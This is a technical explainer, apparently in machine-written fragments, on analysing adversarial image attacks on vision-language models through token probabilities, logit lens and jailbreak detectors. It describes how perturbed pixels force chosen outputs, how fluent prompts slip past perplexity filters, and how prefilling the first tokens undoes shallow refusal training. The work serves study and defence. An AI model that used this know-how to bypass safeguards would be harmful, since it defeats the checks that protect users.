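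The 68% also needs some caution, because a word that suits nearly every photograph can pass the LatentLens test while giving little information about the patch. As a control, Krojer and colleagues trained one model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. About 38% of its visual tokens still passed, compared with 72% for the same model trained on captions. The passing words were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

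Even so, the gap between 24% and 68% is large. A plausible reason is that when visual vectors enter the language model, they most resemble the vectors that words have in its middle layers, often around layers 8 to 16, and don't yet point along the output directions that the logit lens uses. In the nine assembled models, where training left the language model unchanged, visual vectors also change little as they pass through the layers. Their cosine similarity to their own starting vectors often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, while that of text vectors often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers trained the language model on images too, the similarity for visual vectors falls from 0.96 to 0.10, so its patch readings depend much more on what the language model's layers have added.

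### Next words, commas and articles

The unembedding matrix is used to predict the next word, which can distort a patch reading. Krojer and colleagues give an example from an OLMo model and a picture containing written text. At a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". At other patches, the logit lens returned the word that came next in the written text, such as "Tomato". The language model had apparently processed these patches as if they were the written words and begun to predict what came next.

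They illustrate this with one picture and don't say how often it happens with ordinary objects. If it is common, it can mislead an analysis of attacks in two ways. An attack could raise "dog" at a patch by making the patch's vector resemble "hot". It could also make the vector resemble "dog" itself, and the logit lens would then show a rise for "food" or "leash" while "dog" stayed low. The other words that rose at the same patch help to tell these cases apart. If "puppy" and "animal" rose along with "dog", the vector probably moved towards the animal. If "dog" rose together with "chocolate" and "potato", the patch more likely resembles "hot".

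A related cause may explain the punctuation and articles that *When Language Overwrites Vision* decoded from patches of unattacked images. The paper argues that training pulls visual vectors towards the region text vectors occupy, and that the strongest directions the two share encode general statistics of language instead of image content. To test this, the study computed the main directions of variation among the vectors of training captions and removed the top few from the visual vectors. A patch that had decoded to "a" then decoded to "doorway", and one that had decoded to "by" then decoded to "refrigerator".

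The evidence for this change in the decoded words is 11 patches from four pictures, with no rate for how often it works. The observation about next words suggests a simpler explanation. Commas and articles are likely to follow almost anything, so the last layers may produce them at patches for the same reason they do in text. Eleven patches are too few to decide between the two explanations.

In either case, the top-ranked token at the very last layers is a poor indicator of what a patch shows. The target's rank among comparable words may still be informative, because "dog" and "cat" can change places further down even when a comma ranks first at every patch. The best layer also varies. Veikherman and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for an object's material was already strong in early layers, while evidence for colour and the object itself rose sharply near the end. An analyst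 should therefore choose the layers using clean images, before looking at any attacked ones.

One possible remedy is the *tuned lens*, which adds a small trained correction at each layer to bring the decoded distribution closer to the one after the last layer. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens and tested it on four models.

| Language model and vision encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
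|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one model and hurt in three. One likely reason is that it is trained to imitate the last layer's output. This makes sense for text, where training has shaped that output into a prediction. At an image patch, the model discards the output, so imitating it more closely doesn't necessarily reveal the patch's content. The lens's training may also have gone wrong. Its adjustment starts at zero, where the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens, yet in the OLMo model it ended up 31 to 44 percentage points worse than the logit lens at layers 24 to 31. A better-trained version might do less damage there, but it would still have the same target.

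### Maps and the maximum over patches

Most visual positions correspond to a place in the image, so an analyst can arrange the probabilities of one word in a grid and lay it over the image. For Qwen2.5-VL and an image of 448 by 448 pixels, the grid is 16 by 16, and each cell covers 28 by 28 pixels.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested how well such maps outline an object by keeping the patches above a threshold and comparing the result with the true outline. They used RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph. Their score is the total area the two shapes share across all images, divided by the total area that either covers. Maps from the unmodified LLaVA 1.5 scored 59.4% and those from Qwen2.5-VL 63.2%. Training with their loss, which rewards a patch for decoding to the object it shows, raised the scores to 67.8% and 71.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data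 gave 61.2% and 65.1%.

They also write that these maps often work badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, although they measured slightly better maps for Qwen2.5-VL than for LLaVA. Both can be true, because a threshold only requires the word to be more likely on the object than around it. If "cat" has a probability of 0.001 on the cat and 0.00001 on the sofa, the outline can be good even though "cat" ranks far below the top token. This is another reason to record the target's probability at every patch, not just the top token.

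For an attack, the natural map shows how much the probability at each visual position rises over its value for the clean image. The map needn't be dog-shaped, because the attacker usually changes pixels all over the picture, and the finding that information about an object stays at the object's positions comes from photographs of real objects.

A map can also be reduced to a single number. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, looked at objects that VLMs mention although they aren't in the picture. The internal image vectors gave more confident probabilities for real objects than for these hallucinated ones. Veikherman and colleagues describe the score as the maximum over visual positions and layers:

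$$c(o) = \max_{i,\,l}\; p_i^{l}(o)$$

Jiang and colleagues also removed the direction of a hallucinated object from the image vectors, which reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7% on COCO images. So at least some of what the lens picks up affects the answer.

Veikherman and colleagues compared their ranks with their own version of this score, which did little better than guessing at detecting objects on both Qwen2.5-VL (a ROC-AUC of 0.58) and LLaVA-1.6. However, they took the maximum only over the object's marked region and tested whether that region holds the object, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested whether the object is in the picture at all. The score may work for detecting that an object is present but fail at locating it, since a high probability at one stray background patch harms only the localisation.

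Work on hallucinations shows that a VLM can name an object that has little support at the visual positions even when nobody has tampered with the image. If an attacked model answers "dog" but "dog" has very low probability at those positions, the case looks more like an ordinary hallucination. The attack has probably changed how the model represents the image if the probabilities are as high as they would be for a real dog.

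### What a rise or a null result supports

Suppose the probability of "dog" rises at the visual positions, and controls for noise, unrelated words and other targets show that the rise is specific. The altered pixels have then moved the vectors at those positions towards the output direction of "dog". In a causal model with the image first, this holds whatever the user asks. It doesn't show that the model represents a dog at that place in the picture. To support that claim, the probabilities of related words such as "puppy" should rise too, and "dog" should be compared with "cat", which may still be more probable.

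A rise in a token's probability at visual positions doesn't show that the answer depends on those positions, because a model can hold information there without using it, or get the same information from elsewhere. On clean images, LLaVA 1.5 kept about two thirds of its accuracy when Neo and colleagues stopped the position that predicts the answer from attending directly to an object's patches and their neighbours.

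A null result is weaker evidence, because the logit lens misses much of what patches contain even on clean images. The target may be present in a form that only LatentLens could detect, appear only at other layers, or show up as the word that would come next. A flat profile for "dog" is therefore evidence that the attack left no trace the logit lens can detect, but it can't establish that the image vectors are free of the target.

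When no patch in an attacked image decodes to "dog", comparison with photographs of real dogs can make that null result more informative. The analyst runs the photographs through the same model and checks how "dog" scores in the same layers at the patches that show the animal. At the rates Neo and colleagues found, a real object would decode to its name at roughly one patch in four in LLaVA 1.5 and one in fifteen in Qwen2-VL-2B. If patches were independent, the chance that none of 20 patches showing the object would decode to its name would be under 1% in LLaVA and 26% in Qwen2-VL. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real chance of a miss is higher in both models. If an attacked image has no "dog" patches, LLaVA is probably not representing a dog the way it would for a photograph of one, but in Qwen2-VL-2B a real dog might well give the same result.

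## Probabilities at the positions of the user's text

At each position in the question, the model's next-token distribution gives two measurements. The first is the probability of the target word, such as "dog" after "What animal is this". If this probability differs between the clean and attacked runs, the image has changed how the model processes the text. The second is the probability of the token that actually comes next, here the question mark. Some filters use this measurement to look for adversarial text, because a low value means that the text itself is unusual.

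The numbers in this table are invented. The model answers in one word, and the attacker wants that word to be "dog".

| Position holds | Next token | P("dog" next), clean | P("dog" next), attacked | P(actual next token), clean | P(actual next token), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last image vector | "What" | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "What" | "animal" | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
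| "animal" | "is" | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "is" | "this" | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "this" | "?" | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| "?" | the answer | 0.001 | 0.60 | – | – |

The probability of "dog" rises sharply at the question mark, but the probabilities of the question's tokens barely change because the user typed the same ordinary question both times.

### The target word after each prompt token

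The model has learned to predict text at these positions, so grammar limits what the probabilities can show. After "animal", the model gives "is a high probability and almost every noun a tiny one. A noun could follow "this", so the probability of "dog" can rise more there. A small increase in that probability after "animal" therefore doesn't mean that the vector there holds little information about a dog.

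Almost any change to the pixels will shift these readings a little, so the controls for noise and unrelated words matter here too.

The words decoded at a question token also depend heavily on processing at that token. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, decoded the ten most likely words at each question position of LLaVA-1.5-13B. They then switched off either the attention or the feed-forward networks at those positions, nine layers at a time. When they started from the first layer, the overlap with the original words fell by about 90% without the feed-forward networks and about 60% without attention. Removing so much early processing damages nearly everything, so these percentages don't measure how much of the decoded content comes from the image.

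### How image information reaches the answer

The main experiment in the same paper examines how information from the image reaches the answer. Zhang and colleagues used *attention knockout*, which prevents one group of positions from attending to another in chosen layers. They measured the effect as the relative change in the answer's probability, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ the probability after it. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, using six types of question with about 920 examples each, and kept only examples that the model had answered correctly.

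| What they blocked | Where it mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| question positions attending to the image | layers 0–4 | about 60% on average |
| question positions attending to the image | around layer 10 | about 21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| last input position attending to the question | middle layers | up to about 30% on questions offering two attributes |
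| last input position attending to the image | – | little, with a slight effect on questions about location |
| last input position attending to itself | – | negligible |

Most of the image information that mattered went first to the question tokens, and from there to the last input position. The two stages at the question tokens involved different patches. Blocking the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the early drop, and blocking the objects' own patches caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first adds general information about the scene to the question tokens, then details about the objects in it. They found the same order in three other LLaVA models, though the early drop was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

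The last input position may collect information directly from the image, even though blocking that path had little effect. Each test left the path open in about 31 of the 40 layers.

In LLaVA-1.6-13B, removing the image tokens from the last 20 layers did not reduce accuracy on six question-answering datasets. The logit lens usually works best in late layers, where a word it decodes at an image patch, such as "dog", may appear too late to influence the answer. A trace of the image at the question tokens is on the path that the answer depends on.

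All of this evidence comes from unattacked images, and an attack might use another route. The layers may also differ between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *FlowMM* (2025) found little attention between image and text in the shallow layers and more in the deeper ones. This seems to conflict with the large early effect in LLaVA, but averaging attention weights over all heads measures something different from knockout, since a small weight can carry information that the answer needs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, report that altering the image alone can make a model interpret an unchanged prompt as a different task, and that image and text merge in the middle layers.

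### Perplexity and the prompt's own tokens

*Perplexity* summarises how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy of the text's own tokens, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) writes as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens and $w_{<i}$ is everything before it. A perplexity of 20 is what a model would get by giving every token a probability of 1/20. The question in the table has a perplexity of 10.7 in both runs.

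Perplexity became a defence because early automated attacks on language models added near-gibberish strings to harmful requests. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored such prompts with GPT-2, a small open model, and found that their perplexity was very high. A filter can therefore reject any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

A short attack string has little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt. Suppose ordinary tokens have a cross-entropy of 3 and those of a ten-token attack string have 10. A 20-token prompt containing the attack string has a perplexity of 665, but a 200-token prompt containing it has a perplexity of only 28.5, compared with 20.1 for ordinary text alone. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a filter that computes perplexity in short windows.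 In the example above, a window that covered only the attack string would have a perplexity of about 22,000.

### Marking a suspicious span

A window shows roughly where the strange text lies, but not which tokens belong to it. Marking every token with a high cross-entropy would flag rare names and typing errors, and would miss any common word inside an attack string. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label each token using its neighbours as well. In simplified form, the method chooses labels $c_i$, with 1 for suspicious and 0 for normal, that minimise

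$$\sum_i \left[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i\,u\right] + \lambda \sum_i |c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the token's cross-entropy under the language model and $u$ is its cross-entropy if it were drawn at random. The second sum adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every switch between normal and suspicious, which favours unbroken spans.

If eight tokens have cross-entropies of 3, 2, 11, 12, 6, 13, 3 and 2, with $u = 8$ and $\lambda = 2$, only the tokens with 11, 12 and 13 exceed $u$. Labelling just those three as suspicious gives a total penalty of 38 over the four middle tokens, including four switches. Labelling all four gives 36, with two switches, so the method includes the token with 6 in the span. A single typing error with a cross-entropy of 11, surrounded by normal text, would add a penalty of 12 if marked and 11 if left alone, so it stays unmarked. Hu and colleagues also have a version that gives each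 token a probability of belonging to an attack, which is more useful when the edges of a span are unclear.

### Why fluent attacks and altered images escape

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for more natural text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested attacks optimised for both low perplexity and their original goal. Almost all of them passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one whose text was readable.

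A stricter threshold would catch more of these attacks, but it would also reject more legitimate prompts. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A one-letter typo can also raise perplexity far more than reversing a sentence's meaning does. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gave a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd".

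A 2026 method looks for a lasting change instead of a high average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, start from the observation that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. They measure the entropy of the distribution at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The fixed system prompt provides the normal level, and a running total then follows the user's tokens. In the usual form of this test,

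$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - k)$$

where $x_i$ is the entropy in standard deviations above normal and $k$ is a small allowance. The alarm goes off when $S_i$ passes a threshold. With $k$ at 0.5 and a threshold of 4, one spike of 3 raises the total to 2.5, which drains away over the next five normal tokens. A run of tokens at 1.5 adds 1 each time and sets off the alarm at the fifth.

None of these text filters would detect the altered cat picture. Most run a separate language model on the prompt alone, so they return the same score for both images. Running the VLM itself on the image and the prompt could give slightly different scores, as in the table, but the question would still be an ordinary one. The image vectors have no perplexity in most VLMs, because they aren't vocabulary tokens.

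### The last input position

The last input position is the most informative single position to examine, because it can draw on the whole image and prompt, and its output determines the first answer token. If the answer is a single word, the target's probability at this position almost directly measures the attack's success.

Layer-by-layer analysis at this position needs to track several spellings of the target. Using the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers, then fell back to nearly zero as the capitalised form replaced it. An analyst who tracked only "dog" could wrongly conclude that the answer had become improbable, when the probability had shifted to "Dog".

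Token probabilities at the last layer can also miss words that score high in earlier layers. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary analysis of Qwen3-VL-8B using images in which a harmless object replaced a dangerous one. Words for the dangerous object scored high in earlier layers, while words for the harmless one recovered only at the end.

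### Detectors that read the last input position

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the entire distribution at this position instead of tracking one word. They gave LLaVA's 32,000 logits to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per logit. One task was to recognise *jailbreaks*, inputs meant to make a model produce harmful content that it should refuse. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 70.8% of the test jailbreaks, while the classifier missed 7.0%. The classifier's overall accuracy was 90.1% and its ROC-AUC was 0.970. Classifiers trained on the distributions for the next few answer tokens did worse.

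Zhao and colleagues then checked how much of this could come from the test data. A classifier that received only CLIP's vector for the prompt, with no image and no language model, reached 0.958 on the jailbreak task. The harmful prompts often contained telltale phrases such as "without leaving a trace", and their pictures tended to be darker than the harmless ones, even though the researchers had generated the harmless examples by the same kind of process to make the two sets comparable. The classifier had about 1,200 training examples for its 32,000 weights, so it could easily have learned such differences. The result shows that the last input position contains enough information to separate these two sets, but it is much weaker evidence that the model recognises an attack.

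Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, replaced the trained classifier with a list of words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". The detector applies the logit lens at the last input position and compares the logits $z^l$ at layer $l$ with a vector $r$, which has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other token:

$$F_l = \frac{z^l \cdot r}{\|z^l\|\,\|r\|}$$

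Adding the same number to every logit can change this cosine similarity but leaves all probabilities unchanged. For example, if three words have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and only the first is on the list of refusal words, $F$ is 0.85. Adding 10 to each logit lowers $F$ to 0.66, but the first word's probability stays at 87%. $F$ can therefore differ between two inputs even when refusal words are equally likely in both.

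Jiang, Gao and colleagues chose the layers by running six harmful and six harmless prompts and keeping the layers where the gap in $F$ between the two groups was larger than at the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, these were layers 16 to 29. The detector adds up $F$ over these layers as an area under the curve and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. On FigStep, which puts harmful requests into pictures of text, the ROC-AUC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the chosen layers.

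| ROC-AUC | LLaVA-1.6 | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal words, average of four test sets | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |
| Perplexity, average of four test sets | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Refusal words, FigStep images | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| Perplexity, FigStep images | 0.683 | 0.657 | 0.612 |

The refusal words clearly outperformed perplexity, but the comparison shares some of the earlier study's problems. In the image tests, the harmful examples came from jailbreak benchmarks and the harmless ones from MM-Vet, a general test of VLM abilities, so a detector could score well by telling the benchmarks apart. Several of the six harmful prompts used to choose the layers also have the same format as the attacks in the test.

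The tests by Jiang, Gao and colleagues used generated pictures and pictures of text, but no adversarial images made by small changes to the pixels. Success on one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, on LLaVA. GradSafe's ROC-AUC was 1.000 on an attack that disguises the request, but 0.768 and 0.056 on two attacks that use altered images. The 0.056 means the detector nearly always rated the attack as safer than the harmless input. The paper's own detector reached 1.000 on all three attacks.

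The cat photograph would probably not raise a refusal score, because naming an animal gives the model nothing to refuse. A clear rise in the probability of "dog" at the last input position would reveal the attack to an analyst who has the original photograph and knows the target. A defender usually doesn't have the original or know the target, and a real picture of a dog would also produce a high probability for "dog".

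## Probabilities along the generated answer

The last input position determines only the first answer token. Every later token also depends on the answer so far, so a high probability for a word near the end may come from the image or from the words just before it. To tell the two apart, the analyst scores each token of the same answer with different images.

### Splitting the score by position

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the image $I$, the prompt $x$ and the answer tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per position:

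$$\ln p(y \mid I, x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

The attack's gain on the whole answer is the sum of its gains at each position. In an invented example, the picture shows a cat on a sofa, and the analyst uses teacher forcing to score the same attacked answer with both images.

| Answer token | P, attacked image | P, clean image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
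| "dog" | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.40 |
| "wagging" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "its" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "tail" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "on" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "sofa" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 0.014 | 0.00002 | 6.58 |

The attack made this sentence 720 times as likely, and "dog" alone accounts for a factor of 600. As at the visual positions, an average hides this: the mean cross-entropy per token is only 1.20 on the clean image. (Even a good score at every position doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the sentence in free generation.)

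### How one token redirects the rest

"Tail" has a probability of 0.98 with either image, because "wagging its" comes right before it. Comparing two freely generated answers would instead make the altered pixels appear to have a strong effect on this word. Suppose the model describes the clean picture as "A cat licking its paw on a sofa." The probability of "tail" after "A cat licking its" is 0.02, so the log-ratio between the two runs is 3.89.

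With $I'$ and $y'$ for the attacked image and its wording, and $I$ and $y$ for the clean ones, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{tail} \mid I', y')}{p(\text{tail} \mid I, y)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(\text{tail} \mid I', y')}{p(\text{tail} \mid I, y')}}_{\text{image}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p(\text{tail} \mid I, y')}{p(\text{tail} \mid I, y)}}_{\text{wording}}$$

For "tail", the image part is 0 and the wording part is 3.89. The attack led to "tail" only by making "dog" likely earlier in the answer. Once the answer contains "A dog wagging its", "tail" is as likely with the original photograph as with the adversarial image.

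The split depends on which wording the analyst uses to compare the images. If the attacked image gave "tail" a probability of 0.03 after "A cat licking its", the image part would be 0.41 and the wording part 3.49. When the two wordings give very different splits, the image and the wording interact, and it makes sense to report both splits.

*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) gives an example from an unattacked picture of a games console, which LLaVA-1.5 called a "Nintendo Wii console". The first token, "N", and the last, "console", depended on the image. The tokens in between hardly did, since they often appear together in text.

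### Measuring the image's part

To find which tokens depend on the picture, Shen and colleagues scored each answer twice, once with the real image and once with a heavily noised copy. They call the relative difference *visual dependence*:

$$d(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t) - p^{*}(y_t)}{\max\left[p(y_t),\, p^{*}(y_t)\right]}$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability given the real image, and $p^{*}$ is its probability given the noised image and the same earlier tokens. The score runs from −1 to 1. Tokens scoring 0.25 or above are *image-positive*, those below −0.25 are *image-negative*, and the rest are *image-invariant*. The noise scale runs from 0 (untouched) to 1,000 (pure noise). Shen and colleagues used 900, which leaves only a little of the image.

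The table continues the invented example.

| Token and image | P, real image | P, noised image | Visual dependence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", attacked | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | positive |
| "dog", clean | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.98 | negative |
| "tail", attacked | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | invariant |
| "sofa", attacked | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 | positive |

The probability of "sofa" depends strongly on the picture, but it was the same for the clean and attacked images because both show the sofa. An analysis of an attack therefore needs to compare the attacked image with a noised image, to show what the model takes from the picture, and with the clean image, to show what the attack changed.

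A negative value means that the token is less likely with the picture than with noise. This suggests a conflict with the picture when the analyst forced the word into the answer, such as "dog" for the clean cat. A word that the model generated itself may have a negative value for a more harmless reason. With a clear picture, the model might give "on" a probability of 0.50 after "a cat" and "wearing" 0.30, because a collar is visible. With noise, "wearing" becomes unlikely and "on" rises to 0.70, so "on" gets a score of −0.29 although it is correct. Shen and colleagues found that image-negative tokens were more often words other than objects, which fits this explanation.

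Visual dependence is a rescaled log-ratio. When the real image makes a token more likely, $d = 1 - p^{*}/p$, so the threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a token 1.33 times as likely with the image as without it. A ratio of 10 gives 0.90 and a ratio of 1,000 gives 0.999, so the score barely separates strong effects from very strong ones. Like the gain, it does not reflect how large the probabilities are.

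The thresholds are hard to interpret without the noise level, because weaker noise moves all values towards zero. Leaving the image out avoids choosing a noise level, but it removes hundreds of positions from the sequence, and the model may react to the missing image. A white image keeps those positions, but the model can still describe it as a blank page.

Shen and colleagues applied the score to detailed descriptions of 500 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Image-invariant tokens contained most of the objects, real and hallucinated, so a score near zero doesn't show that a word is false. About 95% of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of an image-invariant token, and about half within three tokens of an image-positive one. Shen and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the language side of the model causes most such errors. But they also report that the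 image has little influence on most tokens. If half of all tokens were invariant and scattered at random, 99% of seven-token windows would contain at least one, so the 95% is about what chance would produce.

### Image noise compared with changed words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, compared how much the image and the prompt influence the output. They either added random noise to the image or replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, then averaged the change in the output distribution token by token. The image noise changed the distributions more.

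This result depends on how much noise is treated as equivalent to one synonym, and there is no natural way to equate the two. The synonyms are also meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. Replacing "describe" with "count" would probably change the answer far more. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that small changes to pixels can shift the output more than small changes to wording do.

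Wang and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on the *certified radius*, the size of a disturbance that provably can't change the model's choice of token. For random image noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they give it as

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

where $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies on which the model picks its usual token, $p_B$ is the share for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With shares of 0.90 and 0.05, the radius is $1.46\sigma$. With 0.45 and 0.40, it is only $0.06\sigma$, so a nearly tied choice is about 23 times easier to disturb.

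The proof gives a smaller radius for images than for text, but it covers only the first answer token. It also compares distances between pixel values with distances between word vectors, so the difference in radius has no obvious practical meaning.

Their targeted attack is better evidence about positions. Across 500 combinations of prompt, picture and target text, it made four VLMs produce the chosen text in about 90% of trials. An attacker with access to the model's internals can therefore control whole sentences, including tokens in the middle that would normally follow from the wording. Wang and colleagues note that longer targets are harder. If each token independently came out right 99% of the time, a 10-token text would succeed in 90% of trials and a 50-token text in 61%.

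The positions that matter also depend on the attacker's goal. For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues controlled the start of the answer. To waste computing time, they suppressed the token that ends an answer, and more than 70% of those answers ran to the limit of 10,000 tokens.

### Positions where the model is undecided

An attacker who only wants a wrong description may need far fewer positions. He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, argue that about 20% of answer positions largely determine where a caption goes. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Few Tokens Matter*.) They select these positions by entropy:

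$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.10. The idea of examining entropy at each position comes from work on text-only reasoning models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier work found high-entropy positions to be where the model chooses between lines of reasoning.

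He et al. had three VLMs caption 1,000 COCO photographs and ranked the positions in each caption by entropy. They then altered the images to raise entropy only at selected positions. In their first experiment, targeting the 20% of positions with the highest entropy damaged the captions more than targeting all positions. A later comparison did not reproduce this result. It compared MIE, an older attack that raises the model's uncertainty at every position, with a version of MIE restricted to the top 20%. Damage is the drop in CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human ones.

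| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr drop, top 20% | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.891 |
| CIDEr drop, all positions | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Harmful captions, top 20% | 34.6% | 23.8% | 44.3% |
| Harmful captions, all positions | 11.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |

By this comparison, a fifth of the positions is enough to ruin a caption but does no more damage than the full set. The two differ more clearly in how often they produce harmful content, such as violence that the picture doesn't show. These rates are rough, because the automated judge missed about a third of the captions that people considered unsafe, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

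It is less clear that high entropy is the reason. He et al. also attacked one tenth of the positions at a time, from the highest entropy to the lowest. The top tenth produced harmful captions in roughly 19% to 24% of cases. They write that the rate falls rapidly after that, but they report 20% to 25% for the middle of the ranking and 10% to 20% for the lowest tenths. Those figures show a clear difference only for the most predictable positions, where attacks produced harmful captions less often.

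The attack replaced the most likely token far more often at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy than at the rest. Much of this difference follows from what entropy measures. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.33, a shift of 0.06 in their log-ratio changes which is more likely, but if the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, it takes a shift of 4.6. The formula for the certified radius implies that random noise of the same size would also replace the most likely token more often at high-entropy positions. Without a random-noise control, the result shows where captions are easy to disturb, which isn't necessarily where a disturbance matters most.

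He and colleagues added up the probabilities of a list of harmful words at each selected position and at the next ten. The attack raised this total at the selected positions and at later ones. To see how much of the effect came from the words already generated, they kept the beginning of the attacked caption and changed only the image. With the clean image or a white one, the rate of harmful output fell, most in LLaVA and least in InternVL. Without any image it fell further, but some harmful output remained. So the adversarial image was still contributing at these positions, and the words already generated accounted for part of the effect.

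### The first few answer tokens

For refusals, the decisive positions seem to come at the very start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied text-only models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared these aligned models with the base models from before that training. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, fed the answers in by teacher forcing, and computed the divergence between the two models' distributions at each position:

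$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_t^{\text{aligned}}(v) \ln \frac{p_t^{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_t^{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between an aligned model and another model is the log-ratio of their token probabilities, averaged over the vocabulary with the aligned model's probabilities as weights. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, this divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. The same formula can summarise an attack's effect on all words at one answer position by comparing the probabilities given the attacked image with those given the clean image.

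A model can look safer than it is when a harmful answer has a low probability, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, and all the remaining tokens, given the first, a probability of one. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest.

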